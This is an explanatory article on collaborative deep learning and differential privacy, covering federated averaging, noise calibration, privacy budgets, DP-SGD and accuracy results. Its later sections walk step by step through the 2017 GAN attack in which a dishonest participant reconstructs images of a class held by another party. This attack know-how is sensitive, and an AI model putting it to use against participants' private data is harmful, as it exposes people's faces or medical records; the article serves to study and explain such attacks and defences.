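# Differential Privacy and Active Attacks in Collaborative Deep Learning

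## Shared training, differential privacy and kinds of attacker

Collaborative learning lets several parties train one neural network together while each keeps its own data. The best-known form is federated learning, which a group at Google introduced in 2016 for training on phones. The parties exchange only numbers computed from their data, not the photographs, messages or patient records themselves. Those numbers can still reveal a good deal about the data, so many systems add random noise to them and use a mathematical definition, differential privacy, to decide how much noise to add. Some attackers only observe the training. Others take part and manipulate it so that what the other parties send reveals more, as in the attack that Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz described in 2017.

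### Training without pooling the data

Researchers recently trained a model to predict from tissue slides whether a form of skin cancer will progress, using slides from patients in Cologne, Bonn and Munich. Because moving slides between hospitals is a logistical burden and a privacy risk, each hospital trained the model locally and shared only the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. According to *Explainable, federated deep learning model predicts disease progression risk*, joint training raised performance on the Munich patients by 63% and lowered it by at most 2% on the other two groups. *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* describes a much larger project from 2022, in which 71 institutions used the same approach to improve a model that finds the edges of brain tumours.

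The scheme also suits phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the example of an image classifier that predicts which photos a phone's owner will look at again or share. The owner's behaviour supplies the labels, and the photos never leave the phone.

Training adjusts the parameters, of which there may be millions, until the network makes few mistakes. A loss function summarizes the network's mistakes on a set of examples as one number. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then computes a new gradient and repeats.

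In the simplest shared version, which Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, set out as an algorithm, a parameter server holds the current model. In each round every participant downloads the model, picks a batch of its own examples, computes the gradient on them and sends that gradient back. The server waits for everyone, adds the gradients up and takes one step:

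new parameters = old parameters − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ)

Here g₁ to gₖ are the gradients from the k participants, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Taking one step per round works poorly on phones because their connections are slow and often absent. McMahan and colleagues therefore moved more of the work onto the device. In their method, federated averaging, each participant takes many steps of gradient descent on its own data and then sends the resulting parameters to the server. The server averages these local models, weighting each by its number of training examples, so a hospital with 300 of 1,000 slides contributes three tenths of the average. In their experiments, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Eight German university hospitals used a variant of the method to train a model on heart scans, running 20 rounds with ten passes over the local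 data in each, according to *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*.

Model updates can reveal private data even when the data itself stays on the user's device. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard. Such a model commonly has at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary, and the gradient for that parameter is non-zero only if the user typed the word. Anyone who sees the update can therefore tell which words the user typed. McMahan and colleagues observed that an update can never contain more information than the data it was computed from, and generally contains much less. But this limit does not rule out an update that reveals all of the data, and they conceded that users still need some trust in the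 server.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy puts a number on how much one record can change the result of a computation. Take a dataset D and a second dataset D′ that is a copy of D with a single record added or removed. Two such datasets are neighbours. Let A be a training algorithm with some randomness in it, so that it can produce different models from the same data. In the standard definition, which Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, explain at length, A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

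Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. When δ (delta) is zero and ε = 0.1, no outcome can be more than about 1.11 times as likely under one dataset as under its neighbour. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.72, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000. These factors limit what an attacker can conclude. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Jane Smith's slide was in the training data. After studying the trained model, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure that it was if ε is 0.1, and at most 73% sure if ε is 1. At ε = 10 the limit is above 99.99%.

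The term δ allows for rare failures of the bound. The usual advice is to keep it well below 1/n, where n is the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues justify this with a worst case in which an algorithm satisfies the definition but still exposes each record outright with probability δ, and so exposes δn records on average. With 10,000 records and a δ of 0.00001, the average is 0.1 records. However, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that a single pair of ε and δ can mislead, because it does not rule out highly accurate attacks on training records.

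What differential privacy protects depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one slide, D′ lacks one slide, and the guarantee hides whether that slide was in the data. This is record-level differential privacy. If a record is everything that one participant holds, D′ lacks all the slides from Munich, and the guarantee hides whether Munich took part. This is participant-level differential privacy, which other writers call user-level or client-level. Both use the same inequality but define neighbouring datasets differently, and that definition sets the unit of privacy.

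OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a page from an open-source project, illustrates the point with taxi trips. A person-level guarantee hides whether someone took a taxi at all. A trip-level guarantee hides each single trip but may reveal roughly how many trips the person took. If nobody takes more than ten trips, the trip-level version needs only a tenth of the noise for the same ε. Two systems with ε = 1 can therefore protect people very differently. Budgets are also hard to compare because some researchers define neighbouring datasets by swapping one record for another, which at the same ε gives a guarantee about twice as strong as adding or removing one.

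### Clipping, noise and repeated rounds

To hide a record, the noise has to cover the largest difference that any one record could make to the result, called the sensitivity. The sensitivity of a patient count is 1, but that of a gradient has no upper bound, because one unusual slide could produce an enormous gradient. Algorithms therefore clip gradients, which means that if a record's gradient is longer than a set limit, they shrink it to that limit and keep its direction. A lower limit requires less noise but distorts the gradients more.

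Laplace noise comes from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is Δ₁/ε, where Δ₁ is the sensitivity as the sum of the absolute changes in all entries, and it achieves δ = 0. Gaussian noise, from the familiar bell curve, needs a positive δ. For ε below 1, the classical formula for its standard deviation is

σ = Δ₂ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where Δ₂ is the sensitivity as an ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. In a large network the choice matters a lot. Take a million parameters, a largest possible change of length 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. The Gaussian formula gives a standard deviation of about 9.7 for each parameter. But a change of length 1 can have a million equal entries whose absolute values add up to 1,000, so Laplace noise would need a scale of 2,000. This is a main reason why DP-SGD, the most widely used algorithm for private deep learning, adds Gaussian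 noise.

Neither formula contains the number of records that push in the same direction. If thousands of slides all push a parameter upwards, their effects add up, while the noise stays at the size that hides one of them. Differential privacy is meant to let a model learn such shared patterns. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?*, a tutorial, gives the example of a medical model, which should learn that smokers are more likely to have heart disease but not that Jane Smith has it.

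Training takes many rounds, and each noisy release uses up some of the privacy budget. The simplest composition rule adds the εs and the δs separately, so 20 rounds at ε = 0.1 come to at most ε = 2 overall. (If each computation uses a separate part of the dataset, the largest budget applies instead of the sum.) More precise accounting gives lower totals. For a fixed overall guarantee, the noise in DP-SGD needs to grow only with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps need twice the noise. *Lotto* (2024), which describes a system for selecting participants securely, explains that the noise in each round of federated learning depends on the overall ε and δ, the number of rounds and the most that one client's data can change the sum.

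Processing differentially private outputs cannot weaken their guarantee. If two datasets lead to nearly the same distribution of outputs, anything an attacker computes from those outputs also has nearly the same distribution. No analysis of the noisy gradients can therefore break the bound, and the final model, which the server computes from those gradients, has the same ε and δ. The bound does not depend on who the attacker is or what they already know. It also holds when someone manipulates the model during training, provided that the honest parties clip and add noise correctly, because clipping limits each record's influence whatever the model's parameters are.

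### Who adds the noise, and what the server sees

In central differential privacy, a trusted server combines the participants' contributions and then adds noise. In local differential privacy, each participant adds noise before sending anything, so nobody has to trust the server. The local version reduces accuracy far more, because the noise has to make any two possible contributions hard to tell apart, however different they are, and every participant's noise ends up in the total.

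Distributed differential privacy is a compromise in which each of n participants adds only a little noise and a protocol lets the server see only the sum. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, where the local method needs noise of size 1 from every participant, the distributed method typically needs 1/√n, or a hundredth each with 10,000 participants. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of sources, so the sum then carries noise of size 1, compared with 100 under the local method.

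The protocol is usually secure aggregation, and the version by Bonawitz and colleagues uses masks that cancel out when the server adds the participants' values. Suppose two participants hold the values 5 and 9 and do arithmetic modulo 100, so that numbers wrap round after 99. They secretly agree on a random mask, such as 37. One adds it and sends 42. The other subtracts it and sends 72. Each number on its own looks random to the server, but their sum is 114, which wraps round to the correct total of 14. With more participants, every pair shares such a mask. The full protocol adds a second layer of masks to handle phones that drop out midway. Without it, a server could pretend that a phone had dropped out and ask the others for the means to unmask its value.

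In the keyboard example, the server would then learn that at least one person typed a certain word, but not who. It would still receive the sum of the updates, which can be revealing. When only two parties train together, either can subtract its own update from the sum and recover the other's exactly. Secure aggregation also does not generally provide differential privacy. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) finds that other users' updates can serve as the noise in special cases, but that a guarantee for each user's data otherwise requires extra noise.

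Google's phone keyboard long relied on gradients from the device together with secure aggregation. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that replaced this method. It stretches the original idea of federated learning, because phones now upload the training data itself in encrypted form. Only programs on a public list can decrypt the data, and only inside trusted execution environments, which are isolated hardware that can prove which code it is running. Code that outsiders can inspect adds the noise centrally. The paper acknowledges that current hardware of this kind has known security limits.

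### Attackers and their aims

An attacker on a centrally trained model is usually a customer who can only query the finished model. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the likely attackers in federated learning are insiders. They can follow the model through every round. A server without secure aggregation sees each participant's update separately. A participant sees successive versions of the shared model and can subtract one from the next to get everyone's combined update.

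A passive attacker only observes training and does not interfere with it. An active attacker alters what it sends. A malicious participant uploads updates that change the shared model in a way that helps its attack, while a malicious server can send participants an altered model and observe how their updates change. Either kind of attacker may have one of four goals.

| Aim | What the attacker obtains | Example |
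|---|---|---|
| Class representative | A generated example that looks typical of a class but need not match any training record | A face resembling the person whose photos make up one class |
| Membership inference | Whether a given record was in the training data | Whether a known patient's slide helped to train a cancer model |
| Property inference | Whether a participant's data has some property, often one unrelated to the task | Whether people in the photos behind a gender classifier wear glasses |
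| Record reconstruction | A copy, exact or close, of a training example | One particular photo from a participant's phone |

Differential privacy counters some of these aims better than others. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, it limits membership inference and record reconstruction by definition, but several attempts to use it against property inference have failed. Melis and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the noise protects single records or whole participants. Record-level noise hides any one photo, but it doesn't hide a pattern across a participant's photos, such as nearly all of them showing people with glasses. Participant-level noise would limit every attack they studied, including property inference, but they knew of no way to apply it with few participants and still get an accurate model.

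It is harder to say whether revealing a class representative violates privacy. A classifier has to learn what a typical member of a class looks like, and no single record determines that pattern. Yet if the whole class belongs to one person or one hospital, the pattern may be what its owner wanted to keep private. The noise protects a unit chosen in advance, such as a single record, which leaves open what an attacker who steers the training can still learn about anything larger than that unit.

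## How noise is added to shared gradients, and how large the privacy budget is

*Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (Shokri and Shmatikov, 2015) described an early system for training a neural network on data that stays with its owners. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz attacked this system in 2017. The system uses local differential privacy but sets a separate privacy budget for each parameter, and these budgets can add up to more than a million over a whole network. In 2016, researchers at Google published a version of DP-SGD that kept the budget for an entire training run below 10.

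### Sharing a fraction of the gradients

The participants first agree on a network and a task, and a server keeps the current value of every parameter. Each participant then repeats a cycle. It downloads some or all of the parameters and overwrites its own copies, trains for one epoch (one pass through its own data), and subtracts each parameter's old value from its new one. Shokri and Shmatikov call this difference the parameter's gradient, although it results from many small steps of gradient descent. The participant then uploads some of these gradients, and the server adds each one to the matching parameter. Participants can take turns or work at their own pace.

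A participant can upload either its largest gradients or a random sample of those above a threshold. Sharing only a few gradients reveals less in each upload. It works because some parameters change much more than others in any one epoch, and those parameters matter most to what the network is learning.

Shokri and Shmatikov tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and gave each participant 600 images. Without noise, sharing 10% of the gradients gave an accuracy of 99.14%, and sharing 1% gave 98.71%. Training on all the images in one place gave 99.17%, while a participant training alone reached 93.16%. On a harder set, house numbers from Google's street photographs, sharing 10% gave 93.12%, compared with 81.82% for training alone. Sharing only 0.1% of the gradients on the house numbers gave 74.81%, which is worse than training alone.

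The system was designed for groups such as medical institutions that want to build an image classifier together. Because none of them were expected to be actively malicious, the threat model assumes a passive adversary, who follows the protocol. The server adds whatever gradients it receives and does not check that they come from honest training.

### The noisy threshold test

An upload can reveal information about the data through both the values of the gradients and the choice of which gradients to send. To hide both, Shokri and Shmatikov used the sparse vector technique, a method for answering only questions whose answers exceed a threshold. They first truncated the gradients to a fixed range, from −γ to γ. Two values in this range can differ by at most 2γ, so they used 2γ as the sensitivity. In their experiments, γ was 0.001 and the threshold τ was 0.0001.

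In each epoch, a participant who may upload at most c gradients does the following, using Laplace noise throughout:

1. It adds random noise to the threshold τ.
2. It picks a parameter at random, takes the absolute value of its truncated gradient, and adds fresh noise with twice the scale of the threshold's noise.
3. If the result is below the noisy threshold, it uploads nothing for this parameter and returns to step 2 with the same noisy threshold.
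4. If the result reaches the noisy threshold, it adds new noise to the gradient itself, truncates the sum to the range from −γ to γ, and uploads it.
5. It returns to step 1 for a new noisy threshold, and stops once it has uploaded c gradients.

Failed tests use no extra privacy budget, however many there are. If changing one record raises every gradient by at most some small amount, then raising the noisy threshold by the same amount would produce the same run of failures. The noise on the threshold makes both thresholds about equally likely, so a single draw of that noise hides the record's effect on the whole run.

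If the budget for one epoch is ε, each uploaded gradient gets ε/c. According to the paper's text, 8/9 of this share goes to the threshold test and 1/9 to releasing the value. The pseudocode instead assigns 8/9 to the test and 2/9 to the release, which adds up to more than the whole share. But it also sets the noise scale to 2cΔ divided by the release budget, where Δ is the sensitivity, instead of the cΔ in the standard Laplace formula. The extra factor of 2 cancels the doubled share, so the released value gets the noise that a share of 1/9 requires.

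This is a lot of noise. If b is the budget per uploaded parameter, the noise on a released value has a scale of

9 × 2γ / b = 18γ / b

With b = 10, the noise scale is 1.8 times the largest gradient the range permits, so even a gradient of that size keeps its correct sign only about 71% of the time. This falls to 53% with b = 1 and to 50.003% with b = 0.001, which makes the uploaded sign almost random. The threshold test is also nearly random with b = 1, because its two noise terms have scales 45 and 90 times the threshold.

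Noisy uploads can still be useful in bulk because errors in opposite directions partly cancel when the server adds them. Shokri and Shmatikov plotted accuracy for privacy budgets from 0.001 to 100 per parameter and found that it fell as the budget shrank. Noisy collaboration could still beat training alone if there were many participants and each uploaded a large fraction of its gradients.

### What a budget of one million allows

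The budget in those plots applies to one parameter, but an attacker sees all the uploaded gradients together. The convolutional network that Shokri and Shmatikov trained on MNIST has 105,506 parameters. If a participant uploads every gradient with a budget of 10 each, simple composition gives

105,506 × 10 = 1,055,060

for a single epoch. Uploading 10% of the gradients reduces this to about 105,500, and every further epoch adds the same amount again. A small total is possible, for example by uploading 105 gradients at 0.001 each, but then the uploads contain almost no information.

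Under differential privacy, one record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. For ε = 1,055,060, that factor has about 458,000 digits. Since no probability can exceed 1, a limit this large rules out almost nothing. A pattern of uploads could be almost certain if Jane Smith's slide is in the data and almost impossible if it is not.

A privacy budget of ε = 10 is already too large for the guarantee to mean much. At that budget, an output with a probability of 0.0001 without a particular record can have a probability of 0.9999 with it, as Jayaraman and Evans (2019) show in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*. They list a budget of 369,200 for Shokri and Shmatikov's experiments and note that the budget grows with the size of the network, possibly to a few million. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, put the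 total loss per participant at more than several thousand.

Abadi and colleagues also observed that the noise in the 2015 system relies on an estimate of the sensitivity, not a hard limit. This could matter because the release step in the pseudocode adds noise to the gradient before truncating it, so a gradient far outside the range could overwhelm noise that was only meant to cover differences of up to 2γ.

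ε is only an upper limit on what an attacker can learn, so attacks can fail even when ε is huge. Jayaraman and Evans mention earlier work in which noise with ε = 10⁹ was enough to stop attacks that look for sensitive patterns a model has memorized. But such a result applies only to the attack tested, and a better attack may succeed. In their own experiments, Jayaraman and Evans assumed that the attacker does not interfere with training, so those experiments don't show how well noise this weak would protect against an active attacker.

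### DP-SGD

DP-SGD clips the gradient of each training example and treats the parameters as one long list instead of protecting them one at a time. In the version by Abadi and colleagues, each step works as follows:

1. Select a random sample, called a lot, by including each of the N training examples with probability q. The expected size of the lot is L = qN.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss for each example in the lot separately.
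3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry, and divide by L.
5. Move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

If the clipping bound C is 4, a gradient of length 10 is scaled down to length 4, while one of length 3 is unchanged. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients to balance distortion against noise. The same noise has less effect in a larger lot because it is spread over more examples.

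Clipping the whole gradient means that one example can change the sum by a length of at most C, however many parameters there are. The calculation of ε therefore doesn't depend on the number of parameters, whereas in the 2015 system each parameter adds to ε. Random sampling reduces ε further. If each lot contains 1% of the data, a given example is left out of 99 in 100 steps on average, and the privacy budget used by each step falls roughly in proportion to the sampling rate.

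The rest of the reduction in the privacy budget comes from more accurate accounting. The privacy loss for any output of a training step is the logarithm of the ratio between the output's probability when a given record is included and its probability when the record is left out. Because the noise is random, this loss varies from step to step and seldom comes close to its maximum. Adding up the worst-case losses over thousands of steps therefore greatly overstates the total.

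Abadi and colleagues replaced this sum with a method they called the moments accountant. For a range of values of a number λ, it tracks the logarithm of the average of e^(λ × loss). These logarithms add up over the steps to a total α(λ), and at the end a standard inequality converts the total into a guarantee:

δ = the minimum over λ of e^(α(λ) − λε)

One example from Abadi and colleagues has q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, or 100 passes through the data. With Gaussian noise, each step adds at most about q²λ(λ + 1) / ((1 − q)σ²) to α(λ), so the total is roughly 0.063 × λ(λ + 1). With δ = 0.00001, the best λ is about 13, which gives an ε of about 1.8. They calculated the averages numerically instead of using this approximation and got 1.26. The best general method before theirs gives 9.34 for the same training run. After 400 passes, their method gives 2.55 and the earlier one gives 24.22.

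On MNIST, they reached an accuracy of about 97% with ε = 8, 95% with ε = 2 and 90% with ε = 0.5, compared with 98.3% for the same kind of network without privacy. Accuracy fell further on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as ships, cats and dogs, to 73% with ε = 8 and 67% with ε = 2, from about 80% without noise. Even these results required public data, because they trained the network's first layers on a related public set of images and then kept them fixed.

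DP-SGD also assumes a stronger attacker than the 2015 system does. Abadi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the training procedure, sees the model's parameters and controls some or even all of the other training data. Their method assumes that one party holds all the data, though a participant in collaborative learning can also run it locally. In their experiments, the single-digit ε is a record-level guarantee, where a record is one image with its label.

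### Accuracy and privacy today

For simple statistical queries, such as the average of a column, people usually choose an ε below 1. Ponomareva and colleagues report that people typically accept an ε of up to 10 in deep learning. They argue that with enough data and computation, a model can often have good privacy and be nearly as accurate as a non-private one. Jayaraman and Evans were much more pessimistic in 2019. After training models on 10,000 records with ε from 0.01 to 1,000, they concluded that for complex tasks, strong privacy made the models useless, and the settings with little loss of accuracy provided little effective privacy.

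Recent results partly support both views, depending on whether suitable public data is available. A common approach is to train a network on public images, then adapt it to the private ones with DP-SGD or a similar method. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2025) cites 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1 for a network first trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The 2016 result was 73%, with a much larger budget. With ε = 8, *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) reports between 92% and 94% for a small pre-trained model, compared with 97.2% without differential privacy.

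But CIFAR-10 contains everyday objects much like those in ImageNet, while medical images look quite different. Mokhtari and colleagues trained the same type of network on chest X-rays and on photographs of the retina, with and without pretraining on ImageNet. They measured performance by AUC, which is 50% for random guessing. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen sick patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one.

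| Images | Starting point | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Random | 76.9% | 77.8% | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| Chest X-rays | ImageNet | 78.5% | 79.4% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| Retina | Random | 55.5% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| Retina | ImageNet | 69.3% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

Pre-training helped a great deal on the retina images but only slightly on the X-rays. Mokhtari and colleagues also found that several techniques that worked well on CIFAR-10, such as training on multiple distorted copies of each image, gave mixed results on medical data. They cite better X-ray results from other work, which reached an AUC of 86.3% at ε = 1 and 89.2% at ε = 8 after pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet. The best non-private result they list is 93.7%.

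Results without pre-training vary a lot between studies. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), models that started from random parameters stayed between 50% and 57% on five collections of chest X-rays, even with ε as high as 9. Pre-training on ImageNet raised this to between 61% and 79%. On one of the same five collections, Mokhtari and colleagues' model reached 78.7% from random parameters. The choice of network and training method can evidently matter more than raising ε from 1 to 8.

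ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, remains hard to learn privately from scratch. The best accuracy that *DP-MicroAdam* lists for ε = 8 is 39.2%. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) compares several methods under identical conditions. It reports accuracies of 24.6% for DP-SGD and 27.3% for a newer method at ε = 8, and 18.5% and 21.0% at ε = 4.

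Some methods achieve higher accuracy but give a weaker privacy guarantee. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, reached 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1 and 88.2% with ε = 4, without pre-training. Their method protects the images but assumes that the labels are public, so these results are not directly comparable with those of DP-SGD. The method could suit X-rays whose diagnoses are already in a public registry, but not X-rays whose diagnoses must stay private.

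*VaultGemma* (2025) presents the largest language model with public parameters trained with differential privacy from the start. In tests, the model showed no sign of having memorized its training text, but it is less capable than comparable models trained without differential privacy.

These figures mostly describe training by a single party that holds all the data. The trade-off is worse under local differential privacy. If 100 hospitals each ran DP-SGD with the same σ and C, their combined updates would contain ten times the noise that a central server would add.

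## How a participant can reconstruct a class it does not own

Shokri and Shmatikov assumed that every participant in their system would train honestly. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, attacked the system as a dishonest participant. Their attacker wants to know what another participant's class looks like, for example someone's face or handwritten 3s, but has no images of that class. It uses the shared model, which every participant receives, to train a second network that generates such images.

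### Generative adversarial networks

The second network comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a method for producing new examples that resemble a training set. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and estimates the probability D(x) that x is a real training image. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the method, compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with both improving through competition until nobody can tell the fake money from real money.

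The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

min over G, max over D: average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

The first average is over real images and the second over random inputs z. The discriminator raises the total by giving real images a probability near 1 and generated images a probability near 0. The generator affects only the second term and lowers it by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. Training alternates between one or more discriminator steps and one generator step.

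The generator learns from gradients, without ever receiving a real image. The gradients show how each pixel of a generated image would have to change to raise the discriminator's output, and therefore how the generator's parameters should change. Hitaj and colleagues compare this to a police artist who draws a suspect from a witness's description. Everything the generator learns about the real images comes through the discriminator, so anyone with a good enough discriminator can train a generator without having the data.

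For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data and p_g describe how common an image is among the real and the generated ones. If an image is three times as common among the real ones, D(x) is 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the competition reaches its optimum only when the two distributions are identical and D(x) is 1/2 everywhere. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. In practice, training can fail, often because the generator collapses and produces nearly the same image for every z.

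Early in training, the generated images are poor and the discriminator rejects them with high confidence, so log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training the generator to maximize log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point. With the usual sigmoid output on the discriminator, the change makes the gradient 99 times as large when D(G(z)) is 0.01.

### One round of the attack

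The shared model in collaborative learning is a classifier trained partly on the victim's real images. It outputs a probability for each class, not whether an image is real, so the attacker picks a class it wants to see and uses the model's probability for that class as the discriminator's output.

Suppose the victim holds classes a and b, and the attacker declares classes b and c. Class c is an invention. In the example that Hitaj and colleagues illustrate, a is handwritten 3s and b is handwritten 1s. The participants first train normally for several epochs, until the models reach a certain accuracy. From then on, the attacker does the following whenever its turn comes:

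1. It downloads the current parameters, as any participant would.
2. It makes a copy of this model to use as the discriminator.
3. It generates images and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator gives them a higher probability of belonging to class a.
4. It labels a batch of the generated images as class c and adds them to its own training data.
5. It trains its local model on this data.
6. It uploads the agreed share of the resulting changes.

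The victim then downloads the altered model, trains on its real images of a and b, and uploads its own changes. In the next round, the attacker's generator continues from where it left off. When training ends, the attacker can generate as many images of class a as it likes.

The other participants see nothing unusual. The attacker generates and mislabels the images on its own machine. It still takes its turns, uploads the agreed number of parameters and adds noise if the rules require it. The server does not check the gradients, so it does not detect the mislabeled images.

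### Why the victim's next update reveals more

The model computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. When the victim trains on a real image x from class a, it lowers the loss −log p_a(x), where p_a(x) is the probability that the model gives to class a. The gradient of this loss with respect to the score for class a is p_a(x) − 1. With respect to the score for any other class, it is the probability that the model gives to that class. If the model already gives the victim's 3s a 99.9% probability of being 3s, none of these gradients is larger than 0.001 in magnitude, and the victim's updates contain very little new information about 3s.

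A model can become that confident without learning much about 3s. It may only need to detect a curved stroke to tell them from 1s. The attacker's generator then produces images with curved strokes, and the attacker trains the shared model to assign such images to class c. The victim's real 3s also have curved strokes, so the model may now give them a probability of only 60% for class a and 40% for class c. The gradient for the correct class then has size 0.4, 400 times as large as before.

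To lower its loss again, the victim's model has to learn features that real 3s have and the imitations lack, such as the right number of curves in the right places. The victim uploads parameters that detect these features. In the next round, the attacker's generator learns to reproduce these features too, so the victim's model has to learn finer differences.

The two participants together train a GAN discriminator, with the victim unknowingly supplying the real images and the attacker supplying the fakes. Once the model separates the other classes well, it assigns nearly all the probability for these images to a and c. If D(x) stands for p_a(x), the victim's loss on a real image is −log D(x), and the attacker's loss on a generated image is approximately −log(1 − D(G(z))). Lowering both losses is the discriminator's part of the GAN objective.

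### What the attacker needs

The attacker must be one of the participants, but it doesn't need to control the server or break into anyone's device. It must also know the model's structure and the list of labels, which all participants agree on before training starts.

The attacker does not need to know what a label means. Hitaj and colleagues trained a GAN on about 6,000 photographs of horses from CIFAR-10 and point out that the class could have been called "jj3h221f". The generated images would still show that the class contains animals, probably horses, rather than cars or aeroplanes.

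Training also has to run for many rounds, because the generator and the shared model improve together. Unlike in earlier attacks on finished models, the attacker can see how its uploads change the model and can adapt.

The victim must hold the targeted class, and the result is most revealing if nobody else does. If several participants hold it, the shared model learns from all of them, and the attacker cannot tell whose data a generated image resembles. Wang, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, consider it impractical to assume that participants have different classes. The assumption fits poorly for the three German hospitals that trained a skin cancer model together, if each had slides from patients whose disease progressed and from patients whose disease did not. A generated slide would then show what progression looks like in general. The assumption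 fits better when each class is a person, as in a face recognition system where every participant contributes photos of themselves.

Another possible obstacle is that the model needs an output for the invented class. In the experiments, the digit classifier had 11 outputs instead of 10, and the face classifier had 41 instead of 40. Wang and colleagues argue that an ordinary participant cannot change the shared model in this way, but that depends on the system. A dishonest participant can declare an invented label if participants declare their own labels, as in the system that Hitaj and colleagues attacked, but not if a company designs the model and fixes the labels in advance.

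### Digits and faces

Hitaj and colleagues ran their experiments with Shokri and Shmatikov's code. The shared models were convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns in an image and combine them into larger ones. The generator, also convolutional, turned 100 random numbers into an image.

In the MNIST experiments, the victim held the images of digits 0 to 4, and the attacker held those of 5 to 9 and used the invented class to try to reconstruct the victim's digits. The attack worked in all three settings tested: when both participants uploaded and downloaded all the parameters, when they downloaded everything but uploaded only 10% in each epoch, and when they uploaded and downloaded only 10%. Sharing fewer parameters, which Shokri and Shmatikov had recommended partly for privacy, therefore did not prevent the attack. This makes sense because the attacker needs a shared model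 that classifies well, not the victim's individual gradients, and sharing 10% of the gradients is enough to train such a model.

The second dataset consists of 400 greyscale photographs of 40 people, ten of each, collected by AT&T. The victim was assigned 20 of the people and the attacker the other 20. The attacker obtained what Hitaj and colleagues call considerably good reconstructions of the targeted face, though some were noisier than the reconstructed digits. They attribute the noise to the small dataset and to the model's lower accuracy when participants upload few parameters.

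Another version of the experiment had 41 participants, who uploaded and downloaded all the parameters. Each of the 40 honest participants held the photos of one person. The attacker had no real data and trained only on images it generated, but it still produced a recognizable likeness of its target.

All of this evidence is visual. For the digits, the paper prints each generated image below the most similar training image. It reports no numerical measure of how close the reconstructions are and no success rate over repeated runs. The images are also not copies of training data, which became the main objection to calling the attack a privacy breach.

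In *Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning*, Sariyildiz, Cinbis and Ayday (2019) independently reproduced the basic result. Before testing secret class keys as a defence, they ran the attack on an ordinary shared classifier with two participants. The attacker targeted five classes in each dataset and obtained images very similar to the victim's digits and faces. However, in almost all their attack experiments, including those with keys, the generator tended to collapse to a single image. One image shows little of the variety in a class of handwriting from hundreds of people, but it may be all the attacker wants if the class is ten photos of the same person.

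### Comparisons with passive attacks

A passive attacker could wait until training ends and analyse the finished model. In model inversion, the standard method in 2017, the attacker starts with an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes its pixels to raise the probability the model assigns to the targeted class. Hitaj and colleagues trained a convolutional network on all 60,000 MNIST training images and applied model inversion to it, using exact gradients instead of the approximations in the original method. The method failed to produce clear digits, although it works on simpler networks. They then trained a GAN for each of the ten digits until the discriminator's accuracy was above 97%, and the GANs produced recognizable digits.

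Model inversion fails here because a classifier only has to be right about the kinds of image it encounters, and it can be confidently wrong about others. Researchers had already found random-looking images that a network classified as an aeroplane, and slightly altered pictures of a school bus and a temple that another network classified as an ostrich. Following the gradient upwards from an arbitrary starting point often leads to images like these. A generator is much less likely to produce them if the model keeps learning to reject its latest attempts.

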